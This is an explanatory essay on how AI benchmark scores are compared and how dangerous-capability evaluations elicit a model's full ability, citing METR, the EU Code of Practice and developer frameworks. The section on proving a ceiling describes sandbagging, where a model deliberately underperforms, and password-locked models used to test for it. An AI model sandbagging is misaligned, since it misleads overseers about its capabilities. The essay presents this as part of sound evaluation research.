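Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 2 points in one table and 7 in the other. On the science version, it is 12 points in one and 20 in the other. Google credits both Terminal-Bench rows to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI doesn't say where its Fable 5.1 scores came from, so the differences could be due to effort, scaffold, refusals or chance. The AutomationBench scores are identical in both tables, which suggests that both companies used the same published results.

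Comparisons can also mislead when they mix benchmark versions. Astra scores 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam in OpenAI's table and 73.1 percent on version 1.1 in Google's. Both tables also include Artificial Analysis's overall index. Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index but trails by 49 to 57 on version 5.0. Combining Fable's score from the older table with Astra's from the newer one would show Fable ahead by almost 9 points.

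### One protocol for every model

Independent testers avoid many of these mismatches by running every model themselves. Artificial Analysis prompts all models without worked examples. It sets the temperature to 0 for models that don't reason at length and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value. It also chooses the prompts and grades the answers, so a difference between two scores can't come from one developer using a 32-sample vote or another using a parser that accepts more answer formats.

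A common protocol can still put some models at a disadvantage. A prompt without examples suits models that follow instructions well, and a simple scaffold may lower the score of a model trained to work with a particular program. R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5's score of 83.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own coding program. In Starace's GAIA experiment, the highest-scoring model depended on the scaffold.

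Safeguards are a newer difficulty because they can change which model answers a prompt. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but when a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request is rerouted to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because some prompts were refused or rerouted. On the coding test ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent, so the testers were measuring Opus 4.8.

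On Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World lists 88.0 percent for Mythos 5, 84.3 for Fable 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8. If the fallback to Opus were triggered at random and Opus did the whole of each affected task, it would have to handle about 70 percent of tasks to produce Fable's score. More likely, the classifier mainly flags tasks where Opus is much weaker, or switching models mid-task lowers the score further. Fable's score is the relevant one for a customer who can only buy Fable 5, but it understates what the weights can do.

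Some systems can't be tested under a common protocol. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* used Google's consumer app because Deep Think had no API, and Epoch AI entered the FrontierMath problems by hand. The app gave the model code execution and web search, so its result can't be compared directly with results from models tested without web search.

Independent reruns can also check developers' claims, but they can miss small discrepancies. Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA scores with its own, which have standard errors of 2 to 3 points. At the usual 5 percent significance level, this comparison can detect only discrepancies larger than roughly 4 to 6 points. The six models in OpenAI's September table are all within 3.4 points of one another on GPQA Diamond, so a developer could report a score different enough to change its rank in that row without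 the check detecting it.

### The case for each model's best settings

Let $S_A(c)$ be the accuracy of model $A$ under configuration $c$. A common protocol measures $S_A(c) - S_B(c)$ for one chosen $c$. A comparison at best settings measures

$$\max_c S_A(c) - \max_c S_B(c)$$

The gap between two models at low effort can differ greatly from the gap at their best settings. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard coding tasks, Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 rose from about 11.5 percent at low effort to 30.9 at maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5 or 6 at every level. Fable's lead was therefore about 6 points at low effort and 25 at best settings. "Low" is also not a standardized setting, because each company decides how much reasoning its own levels allow.

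Comparing models at their best settings is the better way to find out what they can do, and it matches how a careful customer would use them. But someone has to find those settings, and a developer knows its own model well and has little reason to spend weeks tuning a competitor's. A model can therefore easily score lower when a competitor tests it. Google measured GPT-4 at 84.2 percent on MMLU with greedy decoding, while OpenAI had reported 86.4 percent with five examples, though the procedures may have differed in more than who ran them.

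Copying a rival's published score can be fairer than rerunning its model, because the rival had a strong incentive to find a good configuration. But the copied score may rest on different tools, graders or test versions, and readers can't tell unless the paper discloses this.

To compare models fairly at their best settings, testers would give each the same tuning budget and tune on questions that aren't in the test. A common protocol is better for checking whether a new model improves on an old one under the same conditions, or when the tester lacks the resources to tune. Artificial Analysis's exception for recommended temperatures is a sensible compromise, though it covers only one setting. Publishing accuracy at several effort levels would allow both kinds of comparison, and would have shown the FrontierCode difference without making testers choose between them.

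### How academic papers describe what they tested

Academic papers also compare models under different configurations, and they disclose this less often. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The search found 112,303 candidates, and an automatic check identified 18,574 of them as evaluations of language models. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

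Few of the papers give enough detail to reconstruct the test:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Full-text papers that state when the evaluation took place | 18.4% |
| Full-text papers on reasoning models that state whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Abstracts on reasoning models that state whether reasoning was on | 2.2% |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about "AI" in general | 52.5% |

The missing date matters because developers update models without changing their names. The missing reasoning mode can matter more, since turning reasoning on greatly raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in Althoubi's experiment. When an abstract reports that "AI" fails at a task, a reader can't tell whether the technology in general fails or only a small model with reasoning off. The last figure in the table is a corrected estimate with a 95 percent interval of 47.3 to 57.9. Before correction, the odds of such a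 general claim about "AI" rose by 23 percent with each year of publication.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models trailed the best publicly available model at the time, using Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year.

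That gap is less certain than the disclosure figures because most papers omit the evaluation date, so the researchers had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may be too late, which would compare old models with a frontier that did not yet exist when the models were tested, or authors who record dates may also choose better models. Papers lag behind the frontier in either case, but the size of the lag depends heavily on the missing dates.

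The audit includes a rough, illustrative calculation that multiplies the effects of older models, missing tools and other handicaps, leaving a tested system with about 12 percent of frontier capability. Four of the factors also involve a change of model, and the multiplication assumes that the handicaps are independent.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better configuration. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors, which journals and funders would enforce. The checklist would let readers see which model and settings produced a result, though it wouldn't make an old result current.

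### Reading the GPT-6 Astra table

OpenAI's September table has dozens of rows and 17 footnotes. The selection below covers four of its six models.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Can the columns be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.7 | Yes, but the scores are too close |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 73.2 | Probably, with few questions |
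| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | – | 65.0 | 63.6 | Only if the tools were similar |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 53.4 | Astra had extra instructions |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4 | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.4 | Not for Fable 5.1 |
| BenchCAD | 95.9 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 82.1 | Only within each company |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9 | 7.8 | – | 30.2 | No |

GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath have no footnotes, so only the general rule about effort applies. Astra leads Sol by less than three questions on GPQA Diamond. The FrontierMath percentages for Astra and the Claude models fit a set of 41 problems, two fewer than the full tier, of which Astra solved 40 and Fable 5.1 solved 36. Even if Fable solved nothing that Astra missed, two equally accurate models would produce a split that uneven 12.5 percent of the time. Astra's ten-problem lead over Opus 5 is too large to attribute to chance.

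On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra trails Fable 5.1 by almost 8 points. If both models were tested on all 2,500 questions, the gap is too large to be chance, but the label "with tools" doesn't specify which tools each model had. A model with a good search engine has an advantage over one that can only run code. OpenAI had no motive to make its rivals look better than they are.

For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra a prompt about writing clean code that a project could accept, which it says "was not optimized for the eval." The prompt may account for some of Astra's 5.8-point gain over Sol. Even with it, Astra scored 0.1 points below Claude Opus 5.

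OpenAI reran the Claude models on the medical test HealthBench Professional and graded their answers with its own GPT-5.4. When Fable 5.1 refused a request, Opus 5 answered in its place, so Fable 5.1's score of 58.1 includes answers from both models. The older Fable 5 scored 60.9, but because of this mixing, the scores can't show whether Fable 5.1 is worse at medicine.

OpenAI and Anthropic handled refusals differently elsewhere in the table. For the hacking test ExploitGym, OpenAI used scores from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. It left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions. Anthropic used another rule for AutomationBench, where, according to Vellum, Fable 5 got a zero whenever its safeguards intervened. A refusal can therefore lower a Fable score, bring in a weaker model's answer, or have no effect.

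On BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, the Claude scores come from a version with three modifications that Anthropic describes in its system card. OpenAI doesn't report making the same changes for its own models. Astra's 12.6-point gain over Sol is a reasonable comparison, but its lead over Fable 5.1 is based on scores from two versions of the test.

The most striking row is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and mentions no such change for Sol or Opus 5. The 92-point rise from Sol to Astra therefore combines a new model with new settings. Much of the rise probably comes from the model, since Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called Astra the best model it had tested. Running Sol with the same two settings would show how much the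 model contributed.

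## What one score can support in a safety decision

A safety decision compares one model with a threshold, whereas a launch table compares models with one another. A developer or regulator asks whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon, and requires stronger safeguards if it can. If a capable model scores below the threshold because it was tested in a weak configuration, the developer may release it without those safeguards.

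### Three questions

People often use one score to judge what an ordinary user gets, what a determined and well-funded user could get, and what anyone can rely on every time, but these can differ widely. If a model solves a task on 30 percent of independent attempts, an ordinary user who asks once has a 30 percent chance of success. Someone who makes ten attempts and can test each result has a 97 percent chance of at least one success. The chance that all ten attempts succeed is about 0.0006 percent.

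| Question | Matching configuration | Error of a greedy score | Error of a single-sample score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an ordinary user get? | The product's own settings and tools, with one answer per question, averaged over several runs | Either direction | None on average at the product's settings, but one run is noisy |
| What could a determined, well-funded user get? | The best available scaffold and tools, a large budget, many attempts and a selector this user would have | Usually too low | Too low |
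| What can anyone rely on every time? | Many runs, with credit only for questions the model gets right in all of them | Usually too high | Too high |

A greedy score can be higher or lower than a model's accuracy in ordinary use because most products sample their answers. It usually overstates reliability because one greedy run can't show which right answers would become wrong if the prompt were reworded or the server were busier.

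The right score for a determined user depends on how well that person can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Someone who writes an attack program can run it to see whether it works, so pass@k is close to what they could achieve, but someone following advice on a chemical process may learn that it was wrong only after an expensive failure. A forum post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends allowing many attempts where that suits the threat, as in coding, and mentions best-of-N and self-consistency as weaker substitutes.

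The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly separates malicious users by their skill at elicitation, ability to write good prompts and assess the outputs, and access to computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds making known chemical or biological weapons, and another for a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes developing new ones. A test with modest prompts and a small budget could be realistic for the first group but far too weak for the second.

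Reliability matters most for safeguards. If a filter blocks 99 percent of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The filter's average score therefore overstates its protection against a persistent user.

### The lower-bound argument

Evaluators often describe a score from one configuration as a lower bound on capability. The argument has three premises:

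1. For a safety decision, capability means the best result that the relevant user could get from the model.
2. That user could run the tested configuration, or one at least as good.
3. The test gives credit only for real successes, on tasks that represent the danger.

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of configurations available to the user and $S(c)$ the model's true accuracy under configuration $c$. If $c_0$ is the tested one, then

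$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} S(c) \ge S(c_0)$$

because the best of a set is at least as good as any member of it. A true accuracy above the danger threshold therefore shows that the model has crossed it. An accuracy below the threshold leaves the matter open, since the inequality doesn't limit how much better another configuration might be.

Elicitation can change a model's score by a large amount. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2 percent with more. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training.

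OpenAI accepts the argument: AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as saying that it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch objects that the whole point of these tests is to find an upper bound. The objection is right when a developer is deciding whether to release a model without extra safeguards, because the developer needs evidence that nobody could get a dangerous result.

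Uneven elicitation also complicates comparisons over time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Starace, METR's researchers call their figures reasonable lower bounds, and spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models but less effort on the rest. The trend across models could therefore be wrong even if every figure is a valid lower bound.

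### How a score can be too high

The lower-bound argument fails if the tested configuration includes help that the user wouldn't have, such as the oracle that pass@k assumes or feedback from an answer key. The test should use the same selector that the user would have. For some hacking tasks, the user can check whether each attempt succeeded, so the pass@k score remains valid. For a question with no practical check, the evaluator should score the answer that the system finally submits.

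A measured score can also exceed the true one by chance. The inequality holds for the true score $S(c_0)$, but an evaluator has only an estimate of it. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the measured score gives a more careful lower bound, with one-sided 95 percent confidence. An evaluator who tried ten configurations and kept the best also needs to correct the score for that selection or measure it again on new questions.

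If a model has seen the questions or answers before the test (contamination), its successes may not reflect real ability. In its March elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) advises developers to keep solutions to test tasks out of the training data. If a model still appears to have memorised a task, an unusually high score isn't enough evidence by itself, and evaluators should look for something more specific, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution or a high score despite poor reasoning. They can then exclude the task and recompute the weights of the others.

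METR sets this standard because developers want high scores on mathematics benchmarks but may prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capability, where a high score can delay a release. A developer could easily lower its score by excluding inconvenient successes as "memorised". METR therefore treats it as a sign of gaming if the total falls significantly after researchers exclude or rerun tasks.

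### Why no search proves a ceiling

Even if an evaluator tries many configurations and none reaches the threshold, an attacker could still find one that does. Suppose 30 configurations, drawn at random from those that attackers might try, all stay below the threshold. The evaluator can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 9.5 percent of such configurations would cross it. If the true share were 9.5 percent, an attacker who tried 20 more random configurations would have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one that crosses it.

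Even this calculation is optimistic, because real attackers learn from failures and copy methods that work. METR notes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. It only asks evaluators to declare that they know of no approach that would predictably produce a dramatic improvement.

A model might also underperform deliberately (sandbagging), and every configuration in the search could then score low. METR suggests testing the evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, it should find the hidden ability without the password. METR considers this check useful but doesn't strictly require it.

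Low scores still have some value despite these objections. A model that fails after testers have tried hard to improve its performance is less likely to be dangerous than one that has only failed a single greedy run. But that conclusion depends on a judgement about what the testers missed, and the score's error bars don't include that uncertainty.

### METR's guidance

METR recommends that evaluators improve a model's performance on a set of development tasks, then measure it on separate test tasks. Evaluators should use the model's highest-performing version with the best available scaffold and tools. They should then read the failed runs and decide why each one failed.

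METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy general fix, such as when the model refuses for ethical reasons or a bug cuts off its instructions. It tells evaluators to fix the problem and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept and serious efforts on the development tasks haven't helped, the run still counts as a failure. A third category covers behaviour that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of tokens. Evaluators can correct these failures at test time, or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept any that remain.

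Counting a repaired failure as a success makes sense in a safety evaluation because an attacker could make the same repair, though it would be improper in a table of launch scores. METR wrote in 2024 that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses.

An example protocol from METR (2024) accounts for chance in test results. Suppose a developer needs 95 percent confidence that a model is below a threshold, but after one run of each task the confidence interval includes the threshold. Under the protocol, the developer must either rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold or treat the model as above it.

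The protocol also requires a correction for stopping early, because each look at the data is another opportunity for a favourable result to occur by chance. If a model is exactly at the threshold, a 95 percent interval falls entirely below the threshold 2.5 percent of the time. An evaluator who checks after each of five equal, independent rounds and stops at the first favourable result would wrongly clear that model about 7 percent of the time.

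METR sets the token budget so that a run can spend at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. The right multiple depends on the threshold being tested. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. A test that stopped at twice the human cost could miss a capability that meets this threshold.

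METR's more recent work shows that the analysis also adds uncertainty. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even METR's expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), from March, reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, and earlier models' by less. When few tasks are hard enough to separate the strongest models, the estimate depends more on the statistical model that researchers fit to the results.

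### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed official text on elicitation is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

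Appendix 3.2 of the Code commits signatories to at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and sandbagging. It lists test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as things to adapt. Signatories must match both the elicitation abilities of relevant malicious users and the scaffolds and tools the model is expected to have in use. The Code therefore requires signatories to consider determined misuse and ordinary use separately, and the two may need different configurations. Under Appendix 3.3, signatories must also test safeguards against people who try to defeat them, and reliability matters in these tests.

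Other provisions concern resources and reporting:

- Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that lower scores. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations (Appendix 3.4).
- The decision on whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation (Measure 4.1).
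- The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must explain the margin and how the team elicited the model. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (Measures 7.2 and 7.3).

The European Commission's text does not specify a token budget, a number of attempts or the size of the margin. Its glossary lists large samples, significance tests and repeated runs only as examples of ways to show that a result is sound. What counts as "state of the art" also changes over time. The Future Society, a policy organisation, explains that such terms let expectations change without a formal revision of the Code, which raises the question of who decides what currently qualifies.

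The public may never see the details, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares documents that eight companies disclosed voluntarily with Appendix 3.2. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

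### What developers commit to

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) states that the company's evaluations aim to measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities. A model that reaches a High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development. If a model may be sandbagging, the framework proposes either elicitation that overcomes it or a conservative upper bound on what the model would score without sandbagging.

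OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but concluded that none reaches High in AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 9 July 2026). A strong result from one realistic configuration is enough to justify extra safeguards. The conclusion about self-improvement concerns the most the models can do, so it needs evidence that better elicitation would not have changed the result.

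A month later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. It based this on internal evaluations and expert assessments. This standard rightly requires evidence that the capabilities are absent, because a developer that waited for a clear demonstration of them would be treating test results, which give a lower bound on the model's ability, as its full ability.

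Anthropic relies less on scores fixed in advance. In version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July 2026, it says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument for safety, and it commits to publishing Risk Reports that cover capabilities, threats and safeguards together. An argument can include evidence that no single score captures, such as why a model failed. But it is harder for outsiders to check against an earlier promise, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment.

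### An invented example

Suppose a developer has decided that a model is dangerous if a well-funded attacker could use it to solve at least 50 percent of a certain kind of hacking task. The developer tests the model on 200 such tasks in three configurations chosen in advance. The numbers here are invented.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one answer | 84 | 42% | 35–49% |
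| Majority vote over 16 answers | 94 | 47% | 40–54% |
| Agent with tools and 10 million tokens per task | 122 | 61% | 54–68% |

The greedy result is significantly below 50 percent, so a developer who used only this result could report with statistical confidence that the model had passed. The interval is correct for greedy decoding, but an attacker has no reason to use it. More greedy runs or more tasks would make the estimate more precise, but the conclusion that the model had passed would still be wrong.

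The interval around the majority-vote score includes the threshold of 50, so the score can't establish whether the model is above or below it. Under METR's rule, the developer would have to collect more evidence or treat the model as above the threshold.

The large-budget result supports the conclusion that the model is dangerous. If its true accuracy were exactly 50 percent, it would solve 122 or more tasks only about 0.1 percent of the time. The lower scores don't weaken that conclusion, because an attacker can choose the best configuration. The three scores average exactly 50 percent, but no user would get that accuracy.

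The conclusion still depends on how the agent got its 61 percent. If the developer gave credit for a task when any submission was correct, and only 104 of the final submissions were right, the score for an attacker who couldn't check the results would be 52 percent, with an interval of 45 to 59. An attacker who could test each submission would still get 61. The tasks could also be contaminated. If the agent found published solutions to 20 tasks and solved all of them that way, its score on the other 180 would be 57 percent, with an interval of 49 to 64. The model would then probably be above the threshold, but the evidence would be much weaker.

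None of the three scores measures the accuracy an ordinary user gets, because the product samples one answer at its own settings. They also don't show which tasks the model solves every time.

### Setting a safety margin

A single score can't show how much a larger budget would add, so the developer runs the same agent at three budgets. It solves 45 percent of tasks with 100,000 tokens per task, 53 percent with 1 million and 61 percent with 10 million, a gain of 8 points per tenfold increase. On this curve, the model crosses the 50 percent threshold at about 420,000 tokens. A developer who had stopped at 100,000 would have seen a score below the threshold, and could have told only from the slope that a larger budget might cross it.

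For a weaker model whose score is still below the threshold, the slope can help to set the margin. One simple rule is to clear the model only if

$$S + s\log_{10}\frac{B}{b} + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} + g < T$$

where $S$ is the score at the tested budget $b$, $s$ is the gain per tenfold increase, $B$ is the largest budget a realistic attacker could afford, SE is the standard error of the score, $g$ is an allowance for better scaffolds and prompts, and $T$ is the threshold.

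Suppose the weaker model has the same slope of 8 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the test used 10 million tokens per task, and an attacker could use 100 million. The safety margin would then need 8 points for the extra tokens, about 6 for sampling error with 200 tasks, and, if the developer allows for better methods, another 5. With that 19-point margin, the model would have to score below about 31 percent to pass. If the curve were nearly flat, gaining 1 point per tenfold increase, the limit would be about 38 percent, so a score of 42 percent would fail in both cases.

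The slope is also uncertain. If the runs with 1 million and 10 million tokens gave different results on 40 of the 200 tasks, the 8-point gain between them would have a standard error of about 3 points, and a cautious developer would use 13 points instead of 8. The curve has to flatten before 100 percent, but it can also steepen if many tasks become solvable only above a certain budget. Runs of 10 million tokens would not show that a task needing 20 million can be solved.

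Evaluators should measure the slope using the kind of configuration an attacker would use. A flat voting curve, for example, shows that more votes won't help, but not what tools or a longer run would add.

The allowance $g$ is the hardest term to justify. METR suggests that evidence could come from having another team try to improve the score significantly, and from later comparing the projected performance with what the model achieved. If outside teams had typically added 12 points to a developer's past results, an allowance of 5 would be too small.

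METR recommends that a developer whose model crosses an early-warning threshold should often pause and build better evaluations before taking expensive measures against a risk that may not exist. It also warns that a developer under commercial pressure might design the new tests to get the result it wants.

### What to report

A reader who wants to use a score in a safety decision needs at least the following:

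- Configuration: the exact model version, prompt, decoding settings, reasoning effort, scaffold and tools, with any fine-tuning or change to safeguards.
- Samples: the number of questions, runs per question and submissions allowed per run.
- Budget: the limit on tokens, time or money, the amount actually used, and the share of runs that reached the limit.
- Selector: how the procedure chose the answer it scored, and whether the model or selector had access to the answer key.
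- Error bars: the interval around the score, and whether it covers the choice of questions as well as the luck of sampling.
- Curve: accuracy at several budgets, where the evaluator can afford it.

The 13-item checklist from Gringras and Salahshoor is a fuller alternative for academic papers. McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring a curve over a wide range of budgets, but an evaluator with little money can start by running the same questions at two budgets, one ten times the other. This gives a rough slope and costs only about a tenth more than running the larger budget alone.
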